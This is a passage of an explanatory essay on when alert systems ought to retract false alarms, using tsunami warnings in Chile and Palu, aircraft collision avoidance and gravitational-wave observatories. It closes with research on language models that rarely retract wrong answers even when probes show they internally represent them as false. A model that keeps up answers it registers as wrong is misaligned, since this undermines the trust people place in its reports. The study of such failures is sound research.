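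A gap between the thresholds for issuing and withdrawing an alert doesn't help if the risk estimate swings widely, say between 0.5% and 3%. The designer then has to smooth the estimate or find out why it is so unstable. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which sometimes reverse their own advisories, have only seconds to deal with this problem.

The rule compares retracting now with keeping the alert for the full hour, but waiting for better evidence often leads to a smaller loss than either. Suppose p is 0.8% and a decisive reading is four minutes away. Keeping the alert for the hour leads to a loss of 15 units, and retracting now leads to a loss of 13 (8 for the remaining risk and 5 for the reversal). Waiting leads to a loss of 1 unit for the four minutes and then, almost always, 5 for the retraction, or about 6 in total. This advantage disappears if the decisive reading is an hour away.

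*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of waiting into a method for bridges. At each step, the software compares the expected cost of closing the bridge now with that of leaving it open, collecting more data and deciding again. The warning threshold changes with the data and costs. But the calculation ends when the bridge closes, so the method does not cover when to reopen it. A system that can retract its alerts needs a second calculation of the same kind for the period after the alert.

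### Updating the probability

Bayes' theorem, which gave the share of alerts that are true, also updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Let a be the chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, and b the chance of seeing it if the danger is not:

new p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an earthquake alert is out and p is 30%. A station close to the supposed source has reported nothing. The station would report nothing with probability 0.02 if the earthquake were real and 0.99 if there were no earthquake. The new probability is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.693), or about 0.9%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the system should retract the alert.

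Now suppose a communications fault, like the one that misled ShakeAlert, may have cut the station off. If the chance of an outage is about 29%, the station would have a 30% chance of staying silent even during a real earthquake. The same silence then lowers p only to about 11.5%, so the system should keep the alert.

Even a much smaller doubt would block the retraction, because with these numbers p stays above 1% if the chance of an outage is more than about 1 in 300. Few operators could be that sure a station was working just after a large earthquake. They can largely avoid the problem by having each station regularly send a message that it is working and has measured no shaking. Operators can then treat a missing message as a sign of a fault and one that arrives as real evidence against the earthquake.

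The same reasoning should apply to AI monitors, although this is an inference. If one monitor reports an intrusion and another finds no trace of it in the logs, the second result is strong evidence against an intrusion only if the logs are complete, because an intruder who had switched off logging would also leave no trace there.

### How long people stay protected

A retraction can save people only the costs they have not yet incurred. In the evacuation example, the remaining cost falls by 0.25 units a minute, which lowers the retraction threshold. The table assumes that none of the danger has passed, so L stays at 1,000.

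| Minutes since people reached safety | Remaining cost (c) | Retract if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.75% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0.25% |
| 40 or more | 5 or less | Never, on these costs alone |

People take cover from shaking for perhaps a minute, so the part of c that comes from taking cover is close to zero by the time most retractions could arrive. But people who have felt nothing may still expect the shaking, as after Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning. That worry is also part of c and can last much longer than the protective action. An operator who leaves worry out of c will conclude too easily that an old alert can be left to expire.

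Tsunami evacuations last for hours, so even a retraction that arrives after 20 minutes can prevent most of the disruption. Compared with shaking alerts, tsunami alerts also leave more time to gather evidence, and sending people back too early does more harm. Retractions therefore need to be very fast for shaking alerts and very reliable for tsunami alerts.

L also changes over time, because it should include only the harm that can still happen. An operator can lower L when the danger has passed, but has to be sure that it has. For example, a tsunami is a series of waves, and the first is often not the largest.

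### Chile, 27 February 2010

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central Chile at 3:34 a.m. The navy's oceanographic service, SHOA, radioed a tsunami alert to the national emergency office, ONEMI, at 3:51 and later canceled it. SHOA's director at the time, Mariano Rojas, explained the cancellation to a congressional inquiry, transcribed in the Cámara de Diputados' *Comisión Investigadora sobre el Estado de la Institucionalidad* (2010). He said the alert had lasted 65 minutes, until about 4:56. In a later lawsuit, the State put the cancellation at 5:10, according to the 30º Juzgado Civil de Santiago's *Figueroa/Fisco de Chile* (2022).

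More waves arrived afterwards. The State's timeline lists waves that instruments recorded at Valparaíso at 5:20 and 5:40. It also gives approximate times for waves at Constitución (5:20) and in the Talcahuano and Dichato area (5:30, 6:00 and 6:40).

SHOA's staff thought the tide gauges showed no dangerous rise. The land network that should have delivered readings every two minutes had failed, so they were getting the data by satellite once an hour. At about 4:14 the Talcahuano gauge recorded a variation of about 2.2 m, followed by a smaller one. Rojas told the inquiry that this was only a little more than a normal high tide, since there was a full moon that night, but the gauge had recorded the tsunami.

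At 4:13 SHOA also asked ONEMI whether anyone had seen a wave. ONEMI had no reports of one, and SHOA took this as a sign that there was no tsunami. Rojas had assumed that ONEMI was in touch with the coast and did not know that its vehicles with satellite links were all in Santiago. Without contact with the coast, ONEMI would probably have had no reports whether or not there was a tsunami, so its answer should hardly have changed SHOA's estimate of the probability of one.

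The Talcahuano gauge stopped transmitting at 5:30, after recording a peak of 181 cm above sea level, according to the US National Tsunami Warning Center. Rojas pointed out that the earthquake could have damaged it. A wave could have damaged it too, so the unexplained loss of data was a good reason to reconsider the cancellation. Instead, according to a deputy at the hearing, SHOA reported by fax at 6:25 that there had been no sign of a tsunami anywhere on the Chilean coast.

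Rojas also defended the cancellation by pointing to the harm a long alert would do. Rescuers could not have worked near the shore while it was in force, and the first hours matter most for people trapped in collapsed buildings. Following the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii would have kept the alert in force for 17 hours. This is a serious argument, because waiting does great harm in a ruined town. Even at the example's 0.25 units a minute, 17 hours would add up to 255 units of harm, and retraction would be the better choice under the rule at any probability below 25%.

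But SHOA could also have kept the alert for one more hour and then looked again, rather than canceling at once or waiting for 17 hours. In the example, an extra hour adds a loss of 15 units, and the loss from the reversal is the same now or later, so the extra hour is worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous wave during it is above 1.5%. Officials could also have sent rescuers in with lookouts while telling residents to stay on high ground.

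It is hard to say how many people died because of the cancellation. Contreras and Winckler (2013), in *Pérdidas de vidas, viviendas, infraestructura y embarcaciones por el tsunami*, counted 181 tsunami deaths, including 55 in Constitución and 21 in Talcahuano, but did not break them down by time. Many of these people must have died before the cancellation. The first wave reached Constitución at about 3:49, before the alert was issued, and the waves that killed 16 people in the Juan Fernández islands came while it was still in force. Only 8 of SHOA's 69 naval recipients got the alert in good time, and ONEMI's duty chief never passed it on to the civil authorities.

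The cancellation also did harm by discouraging officials from issuing their own public alert. ONEMI's director, Carmen Fernández, reached the office at 4:56. Americas Quarterly reported her lawyer's claim that she had pressed for an alert and that the interior undersecretary had refused because the navy had ruled out the risk. The Santiago Times reported that authorities also advised people to go home, and that Chile's Supreme Court had upheld compensation for the families of 20 victims. Digital Journal's *Chile ordered to pay $2.7 million to 2010 tsunami victims* reported that an earlier ruling in such a case had blamed the State for canceling the alert, though it named ONEMI as the agency that did so.

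At about 9 a.m., Chile's president said on television that the expected tsunami had not happened. This reassured Rojas because the information was not his own, but it may well have started with SHOA's mistaken cancellation. Anyone reviewing an alert needs to know where each report came from, or they may count their own conclusion as independent evidence. AI agents that read one another's summaries could easily make the same mistake.

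SHOA did correct itself in time for one place, Easter Island. Shortly before 7 a.m. it learned that a wave had hit the Juan Fernández islands, and it reactivated the alert for Easter Island, which is much farther out in the Pacific. A wave arrived there two minutes after the time SHOA had predicted. By then the islanders were 30 m above the sea, and nobody was hurt.

Pepe Auth, a deputy at the hearing, argued that canceling an alert takes more certainty than issuing one. This is usually true under the cost rule, since the retraction threshold is below the alert threshold. But he went too far in asking for complete certainty, because an agency that waited for it would never retract anything. Chile has since become more cautious. After an earthquake in Russia in July 2025, it kept its tsunami alert in force longer than other Pacific countries did, according to IntelliNews' *Chile lifts tsunami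 alert after Russian earthquake sparks mass evacuation*.

### Palu, 28 September 2018

The dispute over Palu, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, concerns a tsunami warning that lasted 29 minutes. According to *Lessons Learned from Palu Tsunami* (Kodijat, 2025), the earthquake struck at 6:02 p.m., and Indonesia's meteorological agency (BMKG) issued its first tsunami bulletin at 6:07 and ended the warning at 6:36. The tsunami killed about 1,250 people in the city.

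In Kompas' *Land and Sea Disasters* (2018), BMKG's head of tsunami warning said the agency lifted the warning because the predicted arrival time had passed and a tide gauge at Mamuju, 237 km from Palu, had shown a change of only 6 cm. The agency did not know then that a tsunami had already hit Palu. Another official told Tempo, in *BMKG says They are Completely `Blind` about Tsunami in Palu*, that the agency had no sea-level data from the city.

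Indonesia's disaster agency had passed on a different explanation. It said BMKG had monitored the sea for 30 minutes and seen no significant change, according to The Nation's *Tsunami warning in C. Sulawesi revoked after wave subsided*. Thirty minutes of normal readings from Palu would have been good evidence that the danger was small, but a lack of readings was almost no evidence of that.

BMKG denied lifting the tsunami warning too early. The agency said the warning had ended minutes after the last wave, a claim it based partly on phone footage of three waves hitting the beach around dusk (Kahfi, 2018, *C. Sulawesi tsunami alert not revoked early*). Hamzah, a tsunami researcher, replied in The Jakarta Post's *Finger pointing over tsunami warning* (2018) that the tsunami had struck Mamuju about 50 minutes after the earthquake, which would have been about 15 minutes after BMKG lifted the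 warning.

Video evidence supports BMKG's account of the timing in the city. In *Nearly Instantaneous Tsunamis Following the Mw 7.5 2018 Palu Earthquake*, Carvajal, Araya‐Cornejo and colleagues analyzed 38 videos from phones and security cameras. Waves hit one hotel 100 seconds after the shaking and had probably devastated western Palu within four to six minutes of the earthquake. Power and communications failed at 6:04, so the local disaster offices received neither the warning nor its withdrawal. Lifting the warning therefore probably caused few, if any, of the deaths in Palu. The disagreement about Mamuju remains unresolved, because a larger wave could have followed the 6 cm change.

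Withdrawing the warning was still a bad decision, because BMKG could not have known at 6:36 that the waves were over. At the time, the footage it later used in its defense would have been a reason to keep the warning. A small reading at a distant gauge was also weak evidence of what the waves were doing inside Palu Bay, where underwater landslides close to the shore had probably helped cause the tsunami. Even the gauge inside the bay missed the shortest waves, according to Carvajal and colleagues, because it took one reading a minute and the waves came only a minute or two apart.

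According to UNESCO slides posted on OceanExpert, an online directory of marine science, the warning followed the agreed procedure, with no human or instrument error. If so, the procedure was at fault, because it let staff end a warning without any reading from the place at greatest risk. A better procedure would require readings taken inside the warned area by instruments that can detect that kind of wave. If those instruments have failed, the warning should stay in force until someone on the coast can report what has happened.

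### Machine learning with revocable decisions

Researchers have tested learned models that can withdraw an early decision, though not on public alerts. In this field, called early classification of time series, a program watches a series of measurements, such as a patient's heartbeat, and must classify the series before it is complete. Waiting improves accuracy but carries a penalty. Most methods allow only one decision. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) studies penalties that change over time but still treats the problem as triggering a single prediction.

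*Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu et al., 2021) describes a program that can change its decision. In its example, the camera on a car traveling at 120 km/h detects a dark shape 300 m ahead. The car brakes even though the chance that the shape is an obstacle is only 0.8%. When the car gets closer, its radar finds nothing, and the car releases the brake. By the cost rule, braking at 0.8% makes sense only if a collision would be at least 125 times as bad as braking.

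Their method adds up three costs:

total cost = cost of a wrong final decision + cost of delay up to the last decision + cost of every change

The program changes its decision only if its current prediction differs from the earlier one, changing now looks better than changing later, and changing has a lower expected loss than keeping the earlier decision. Unlike the simple retraction threshold, this rule accounts for the benefit of waiting.

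Achenchabe and colleagues compared three programs on 34 datasets. One could never change its decision, one could change it but didn't factor in the penalty for doing so, and one did factor it in. Only 3% of first decisions were worth changing when the penalty for delay was low, and 8% when it was medium. Even so, both revocable programs did significantly better than the irrevocable one over a wide range of penalties. The revocable program that factored in the penalty for changes did significantly better than the one that didn't in almost a third of the penalty combinations. The advantage over the irrevocable program disappeared when the penalty for a change was more than about a tenth of the penalty for a wrong decision.

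These results are encouraging for AI monitors, because the programs were learned models and found useful changes even though there were few to find. But the experiments penalized both kinds of error equally, and the penalty for a change was the same in either direction. Missing a real danger is usually far worse than raising a false alert, and a mistaken retraction can kill people. The method allows for unequal penalties, so researchers could repeat the comparison with penalties based on real alerts.

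### Automatic retraction or human approval

Human approval delays a retraction but may prevent a wrong one. In the evacuation example, a five-minute delay for approval adds 1.25 units of loss, while a wrong retraction can add up to 1,000. Approval is worthwhile if it stops at least one wrong retraction for every 800 retractions reviewed. With a warning about shaking, a retraction would lose nearly all its value in those five minutes, so software has to send it without waiting for approval.

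Chile and Palu are reasons not to expect too much from human approval. People made both decisions. In Chile, Rojas said that SHOA's oceanographers agreed with him. *Tsunami in Indonesia*, published by GFZ, the German research center that led the building of Indonesia's warning system, attributes the cancellation at Palu to the warning center's staff. Requiring approval from another person looking at the same poor data would probably have changed nothing.

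Software could have helped more by checking the evidence. Before accepting a retraction, it could list the instruments inside the warned area, mark the ones that had stopped reporting, and prompt the duty officer for a reason to ignore them. At Palu, that list would have shown staff that they had no readings from the city. The software should not block the retraction outright, because the officer may have good evidence that the software cannot access, such as a call from the harbor.

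The best arrangement is probably to let software retract some alerts alone and require a person's approval for others. Software can retract an alert alone when the protective action lasts only seconds, or when it has found a definite fault behind the alert, such as a broken sensor whose reading no working sensor supports. A person should approve any retraction that sends people back toward a possible danger, especially if the case for retracting rests on missing data. That person should be on duty and have full authority, or the approval could take as long as it did in Ontario. An AI monitor that watches for attacks needs particular care, because an attacker who learns what triggers an automatic retraction can try to fake it.

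### An "under review" message

An operator who doubts an alert but can't yet retract it could tell people that it is under review. This would be honest, and it could stop the alert from spreading further while staff check it. But people might treat the notice as a retraction and leave safety.

That risk depends on p, which is 11.5% for the station that may have lost its connection. With the loss figures from the evacuation example, if 10% of the evacuees went home after reading the message, the expected loss would be 11.5 units, compared with 15 units for keeping everyone out for the full hour. If p were 1.5%, the same behavior would lead to an expected loss of only 1.5 units. The message is therefore safest when p is close to the retraction threshold, and most useful when the decisive evidence is not expected soon.

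There is little evidence about how people respond to such messages, but the Chilean case suggests that they can be misread. At 4:13, SHOA's oceanographer told ONEMI by radio that the instruments suggested no tsunami and asked for reports from the field. The alert was still in force, but a television program later presented a rescue worker's recording of the call as the cancellation, according to the Cámara de Diputados transcript. The former undersecretary also told the inquiry that from about 4:30, before the cancellation arrived by fax, he had heard radio conversations ruling out a tsunami. If emergency officials can mistake an expression of doubt for a cancellation, evacuees probably will too.

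Silence also has a drawback, because people who hear nothing look for information elsewhere. The public should probably get an "under review" message only if the wait will be long, and the message should begin by telling people to stay where they are. The status is useful to staff and machines at almost any probability that the alert is false. It can stop a dispatcher from sending more officers or a program from passing the alert on, while doors stay locked and trains keep running slowly.

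## Two systems built to reverse their own alerts

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can order a pilot to climb and, seconds later, to descend instead. Gravitational-wave observatories alert astronomers automatically, usually within a minute. In their latest long observing run, they withdrew about one alert in ten. The designers of both systems assumed that some alerts would be wrong and decided in advance how to change them, which the agencies in Hawaii and Washington had not done.

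### How TCAS changes its orders

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is mandatory on large airliners worldwide. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and altitude from the replies. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS turns those readings into orders.

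The first message, "Traffic, Traffic", prompts the pilots to look for the other plane. TCAS then extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the planes will be closest and how far apart they will be. If the time and the distance are both small, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots how fast to climb or descend, or what to avoid. To choose a direction, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the one that leaves more room between the planes. It then picks the gentlest rate that leaves enough room.

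TCAS can change an advisory as the encounter develops. It can strengthen a climb from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it, or reverse it to a descent. When the encounter is over, it announces "Clear of Conflict", whether or not the planes would have collided. It has no message to indicate that an advisory was unnecessary.

If both planes have TCAS, the system that orders a climb on one plane also signals the system on the other not to order a climb. Sometimes both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, and then the one on the plane with the higher identification number reverses its order. The rule is arbitrary, but it means neither plane loses time waiting for the other to give way.

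### The missing reversals over Japan and Germany

On 31 January 2001, an air traffic controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS told that plane to climb and the other to descend. The captain of the first plane followed the controller and the crew of the second followed TCAS, so both planes descended. The first captain saw the other plane in time to dive under it, but the dive injured about 100 people on board.

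Much the same thing happened over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, but neither crew saw the other plane in time. A controller told a Russian passenger jet to descend while its TCAS instruction was to climb. The crew descended, and so did a cargo plane following its own TCAS instruction to descend. The collision killed all 71 people on the two planes. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented it by detecting that one plane was not complying and changing the other plane's instruction from descend to climb. Its rules at the time did not allow that reversal.

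Engineers later changed the rules in version 7.1 of TCAS II, the type that airliners use. If the planes are still converging because one has not followed its order, the new version reverses the order to the plane that is complying.

TCAS's order to the cargo plane was sensible at the time but became deadly because of what the other crew did. A system therefore has to track how people respond to its orders, as well as the danger, to know when to reverse one. By inference, the same applies to AI monitors, because people may keep acting on a canceled alert, as the principal did at Kenwood High School.

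### How ACAS X prices a reversal

Version 7.1 added another rule to an already large collection. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has sponsored a successor called ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of numbers. The designers assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer works out the instruction with the lowest penalty for every situation.

Kochenderfer and colleagues rank the costs by size but don't publish the figures. A near collision has a large cost and an advisory has a small one. Reversing an advisory has its own cost, as does increasing the required climb or descent rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the same order.

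The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, which works backward from the moment of a possible collision. At that moment, the cost of each situation is known: large if the planes are at the same altitude and zero if they are well apart. One step earlier, the computer calculates the cost of each possible order:

cost of an order = its own price + the sum of (probability of each next situation × lowest cost from there)

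It stores the order with the lowest penalty for each situation, then moves back another step and repeats the calculation. The full table may need to cover 10 million situations, but a desktop computer could fill it in about 10 minutes in 2012. In flight, the system estimates the planes' positions and speeds once a second and looks up the answer, weighing several nearby entries because its sensors are imprecise.

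A system can penalize reversals only if it keeps track of its last advisory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives this as the reason its collision-avoidance model, loosely based on ACAS X, includes the previous advisory in the description of each situation. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the ACAS X tables because the networks take up less memory, so learned models can follow this kind of logic. An AI monitor that scores each new piece of data without a record of its earlier alerts cannot penalize changing them.

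### What a higher reversal price does

The general cost rule already included a cost for reversing an alert, but it compared only two choices at one moment. With dynamic programming, that cost also affects whether the system should issue the alert at all.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points, an advisory 10 and a reversal R. These figures are made up. Another plane is approaching at almost the same altitude, and there is a 30% chance that the direction that looks best now will turn out to be wrong. If the first advisory is right, there is no risk of a collision. If it's wrong, the system has to reverse it, and the late change leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision, which is an expected penalty of 10 points. The system could instead wait a few seconds until the right direction is clear, but the late start also leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision.

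cost of alerting now = 10 + 0.3 × (R + 10) = 13 + 0.3R

cost of waiting = 10 + 10 = 20

If R is 10, alerting now carries a penalty of 16 units and is the better choice. If R is 50, the penalty is 28 units, so the system waits. The better choice changes when R is about 23. Above that value, the system never has to reverse its order in this encounter, but the chance of a collision rises from 0.03% to 0.1%.

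ACAS X produces the same kind of delay. A simplified version of its table has a small notch where the planes are at nearly the same altitude and the best choice is to wait and see which ends up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay.

The reversal penalty, R, also affects orders the system has already given. In the example, a reversal is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than R ÷ 10,000, which is 0.1 percentage points when R is 10 and 0.5 points when R is 50. If R were 5,000, the system would keep an order with a 40% chance of a collision even if switching to another would remove the risk entirely. At Überlingen, the rules prevented the one reversal that mattered, as an infinite penalty would have.

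A designer who wants fewer embarrassing reversals should therefore choose the penalty for reversing an alert carefully. A moderate penalty makes the system wait for better evidence, while a very high one makes it leave mistaken alerts in place.

### Simulated results against TCAS

Mid-air collisions are extremely rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, estimated that a jet airliner could fly continuously for more than 11,000 years, on average, before having one. Many TCAS alerts are therefore unnecessary. About half of the advisories recorded in the United States over several years came from planes passing safely, 500 feet apart in altitude, while their pilots kept watch by eye.

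In simulations, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40%, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues. Their article also gives the safety gain as 54%, but that is the share of the risk that remained, based on the article's own figures (0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS). In encounters with 500 feet of separation, alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598.

In one of these encounters, two planes were leveling off 500 feet apart. TCAS ordered one to descend through the other's altitude, reversed the order to a climb, and then weakened the climb order. ACAS X only told the pilots not to descend, which they probably weren't planning to do.

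ACAS X did worse than TCAS when planes approached parallel runways, issuing 38% more advisories. The designers had not included these approaches in the model used to compute the table. The table gives the best advisories only for the situations its designers described, and this limit applies at least as strongly to a learned model.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports how often each system reversed itself in the same 293,101 simulated encounters. TCAS issued 252,656 alerts and made 1,029 reversals, while ACAS X issued 121,267 alerts and made 556 reversals. ACAS X made 46% fewer reversals mainly because it issued 52% fewer alerts. Its reversal rate was higher, at one for every 218 alerts compared with one for every 245 with TCAS. ACAS X may have dropped the easy cases and kept the difficult ones, where a change of direction is more likely. The two systems differ in so many ways that this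 comparison can't isolate the effect of the reversal penalty.

### Alerts that begin as provisional

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from violent events such as the merger of two black holes or neutron stars. LIGO's two detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan search for them together. A merger involving a neutron star may also give off light that fades quickly, so astronomers want to point telescopes at it as soon as possible. But the detectors also pick up vibrations, stray laser light and short bursts of noise called glitches, some of which resemble a merger.

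In the second observing run, which ended in 2017, people checked every candidate before astronomers heard about it, as *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (2019) describes. By the end of that run, an alert usually went out within 30 minutes, according to *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* (2021). Software now sends the first notice before anyone checks it. *Swiftly chasing gravitational waves across the sky in real-time* (2024) measured a median of about 34 seconds from the merger to the alert's arrival.

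The observatories made up for the missing check by giving each notice a type that shows how far the review has gone. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, part of a guide for astronomers, describes the sequence of notices.

| Notice | When it goes out | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Up to a minute before the merger | Software expects a merger |
| Preliminary | Within 1–10 minutes | Software has found a candidate that nobody has checked |
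| Initial | Within 24 hours, possibly 4 if a neutron star is involved | People have checked the candidate and kept it |
| Retraction | Within the same deadline | People have checked the candidate and withdrawn it |
| Update | Whenever the analysis improves | The position or significance has changed |

The alert threshold is a false alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least as convincing. A possible merger counts as significant if its rate is below one per six months in at least one search program. Several programs run at once, so the observatories expect about one false significant alert a month from the merger searches. They expect another one a year from searches for other kinds of bursts.

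The fourth observing run lasted almost 30 months, so these rates would have produced about 32 false alerts if the detectors had never paused. The observatories retracted 29 alerts. The match is rough, because the detectors did pause and a few false alerts were probably never retracted, but it suggests the designers had a good idea of how often their system would be wrong. Few operators of public alerts publish their expected rate of false alerts in advance.

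LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA also sends out weaker candidates, labeled as low-significance. Its public list gives a count of 5,136 for the fourth run. Nobody vets these candidates, and the collaboration tells astronomers so in the guide.

### When "over 99%" was wrong

Alerts for possible mergers also give the probability that the signal came from space rather than from a source on Earth. The public list shows a candidate from 17 October 2025, later retracted, as 98% likely to be terrestrial. An astronomer who read that figure would have had reason to expect a retraction.

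On 22 August 2019, a preliminary alert put the probability of a neutron-star merger at over 99%, with a stated false alarm rate of about one in five billion years. *Las Cumbres Observatory Gravitational-Wave Follow-up in the Third and Fourth Observing Runs* (2026) records that Las Cumbres triggered its telescopes 14 minutes later and imaged 36 galaxies. The alert was false, and the gravitational-wave observatories retracted it.

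Only one detector recorded the signal. *GWTC-2* (2020), a catalog of detections, explains that the live software estimates false alarm rates from data already collected, and that single-detector candidates are especially vulnerable to noise unlike anything in that data. The estimated rate of one false alarm in five billion years therefore accounted only for familiar noise. An AI monitor's confidence is probably unreliable in the same way for inputs unlike its training data, so a very high score from a single source should not exempt an alert from review.

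### How many alerts the observatories withdrew

The table covers the third and fourth runs. The figures for the first part of the third run and the last part of the fourth come from subtraction.

| Part of run | Public alerts | Retracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third run, first part | 41 | 8 | 20% |
| Third run, second part | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| Fourth run, first part | 93 | 11 | 12% |
| Fourth run, second part | 114 | 9 | 8% |
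| Fourth run, last part | 76 | 9 | 12% |

The third run had 24 retractions out of 80 alerts, according to *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality during the O3 run* (2022). *QoQ* (2023) attributes 23 of them to noise from the instruments or their surroundings and one to an alert sent by mistake. About half of the 24 showed obvious loud noise. The rest showed almost no visible noise, which must have made them harder to judge.

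The quickest improvement came from repairing the detectors rather than changing the retraction procedure. During the second part of the third run, engineers at both LIGO sites reduced the noise from scattered light, and the share of alerts retracted fell from 55% to 21%.

*GWTC-4.0* (2025) and *GWTC-5.0* (2026) report 20 retractions in the first two parts of the fourth run. Seven began as early warnings that the full searches did not confirm once the rest of the data arrived. The other 13 were each significant in only one search program. In both groups, the system sent the alert without waiting for a second signal, then retracted it when none came.

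By October 2024, the observatories had retracted every early warning they had sent in the fourth run. *Swiftly chasing gravitational waves across the sky in real-time* also found that the delay in sending alerts used up most of the lead time that early warnings were supposed to provide.

Later, more careful searches did not confirm any of the 24 candidates retracted in the third run or the 20 retracted in the first two parts of the fourth. With no known mistakes in 44 retractions, the true rate of mistaken retractions is probably below about 7%. The later searches share some methods and data with the live ones, so they are not a fully independent check.

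The observatories do not retract every doubtful candidate. One from 22 April 2024 initially had an estimated false alarm rate below one in 100,000 years. As more background data came in, the estimate rose to about one in 35 days, a change of more than a millionfold. The observatories published the new figure and left the candidate on the list. *GWTC-5.0* later put its probability of being real below 50%. Correcting the estimate without retracting the candidate suited the evidence, which had become weak but did not point to a definite fault.

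### The people and software behind a retraction

In the third run, a rapid response team took a median of 35 minutes to decide whether to retract a candidate. It then labeled the candidate "ADVOK" if it found no reason to retract it, or "ADVNO" if it did. *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events* (2026) reports that the fastest manual decision took about 20 minutes. The system's designers aimed to deliver automated checks within 5 minutes so that people could decide within 10. For harder cases, they set limits of an hour and a day.

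The automated report checks for faults such as ground vibration or a glitch near the signal. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth* (2026) explains that a flagged fault sends the candidate to the response team for a closer look, while a clean report means nobody has to investigate further right away. Volunteers still re-examine every candidate later. After the first part of the run, the team replaced the single threshold for all checks with a separate one for each, based on how often that check had been right, which reduced spurious flags.

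One of the checks uses a neural network, described in *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026), that looks for glitches in images of the data. On 8 July 2023, software announced a black hole merger, and the network gave a 97.8% probability that a glitch was present at the same moment. The observatories retracted the alert about 40 minutes after detecting the candidate. The network thus helped people withdraw a real alert, although it was checking another program's work rather than its own.

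In tests, the network caught 95% to 98% of glitches and wrongly reported a glitch in at most 4% of clean samples. But it missed 14% to 18% of glitches of one type that was scarce in its training data. Finding a glitch doesn't prove that an alert is false, because more than 30% of the candidates in the first catalog from the fourth run had one nearby. Someone still has to decide whether the glitch explains the signal or only overlaps with it.

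This work takes many people. LIGO (2025) reported that more than 600 people took shifts or agreed to be on call during the fourth run, for only 283 candidates. NASA's *Gravitational Wave Network* predicts more than 500 public alerts a year once the detectors improve, nearly five times the recent rate, so the automated checks will have to settle more cases.

### What other alert systems could copy

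ACAS X assigns an explicit penalty to each reversal, which forces its designers to decide when a change of orders justifies the confusion it causes. The observatories leave that decision to people's judgment, but they give each alert a named status and a deadline for review. ACAS X hardly needs a deadline, because it recalculates its advice every second.

An AI monitor could combine these features. It could store the status of each alert, weigh the drawbacks of changing an alert when it recalculates, and require a decision by a set time. Without a deadline, people have to guess what silence means, as they did after the excessive earthquake warnings that Japan never withdrew. By contrast, an astronomer who receives a preliminary notice of a significant candidate can expect a confirmation or a retraction within a day.

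The main reason for caution is who receives the alerts. Pilots train to follow TCAS and hear it through equipment built into the cockpit, yet the crew at Überlingen obeyed a controller instead. Astronomers know that a preliminary notice is provisional, and a false one wastes some of their telescope time. Most people have never practiced responding to a missile alert, and someone running for shelter may not notice the word "preliminary" or know what it means. Astronomers kept observing when three in ten notices were withdrawn in the third run, but residents who saw evacuation orders withdrawn at that rate might well ignore the next one.

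The tasks also differ. Engineers can describe an encounter between two planes with a few positions and speeds, and physics limits what can happen next. Nobody has a comparable model of what a student will do after writing something worrying. The observatories can search their recordings again months later and learn which alerts were probably real, but a company that reports a user to the police may never find out whether it was right.

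Alert volume is another obstacle. The observatories vetted about nine significant candidates a month with a pool of 600 people. Gaggle's software sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, about 120 alerts a month. Reviewing each alert that carefully would take far more staff than a district could afford, or software that could detect some of its own false alerts.

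## Whether language models can recognise their own false alerts

A language model used as a monitor would save reviewers a lot of work if it withdrew its own false alerts. It would have to notice its errors, admit them, and keep correct alerts when someone objects without giving a reason. A model can be good at one of these three things and bad at the others.

Researchers have mostly tested these abilities with trivia, exam questions and arithmetic, because the answers are easy to check. Any conclusion about live alerts is an inference from those results.

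### Errors a model could have noticed

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted there, so the model had the knowledge to reject each one. They then put each answer back into the original conversation and let the model continue writing, to see whether it would retract the answer.

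The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. The best result came from Llama 3.1-8B, which retracted 26% of its wrong answers to questions like the one about New York. The worst came from Olmo2-7B, which retracted 1.5% of its wrong answers when asked to name a celebrity's child. The models' retractions were usually justified, since 77% to 99% of the retracted answers were wrong.

When a model fails to retract a false answer, it might have represented the answer internally as true, or it might have represented it as false without saying so. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on true and false answers from other datasets. The probe's reading, which they call the model's belief, predicted whether the model would retract an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When they altered the internal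 activity to resemble that for a false answer, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, and when they altered it the other way, the models retracted almost none.

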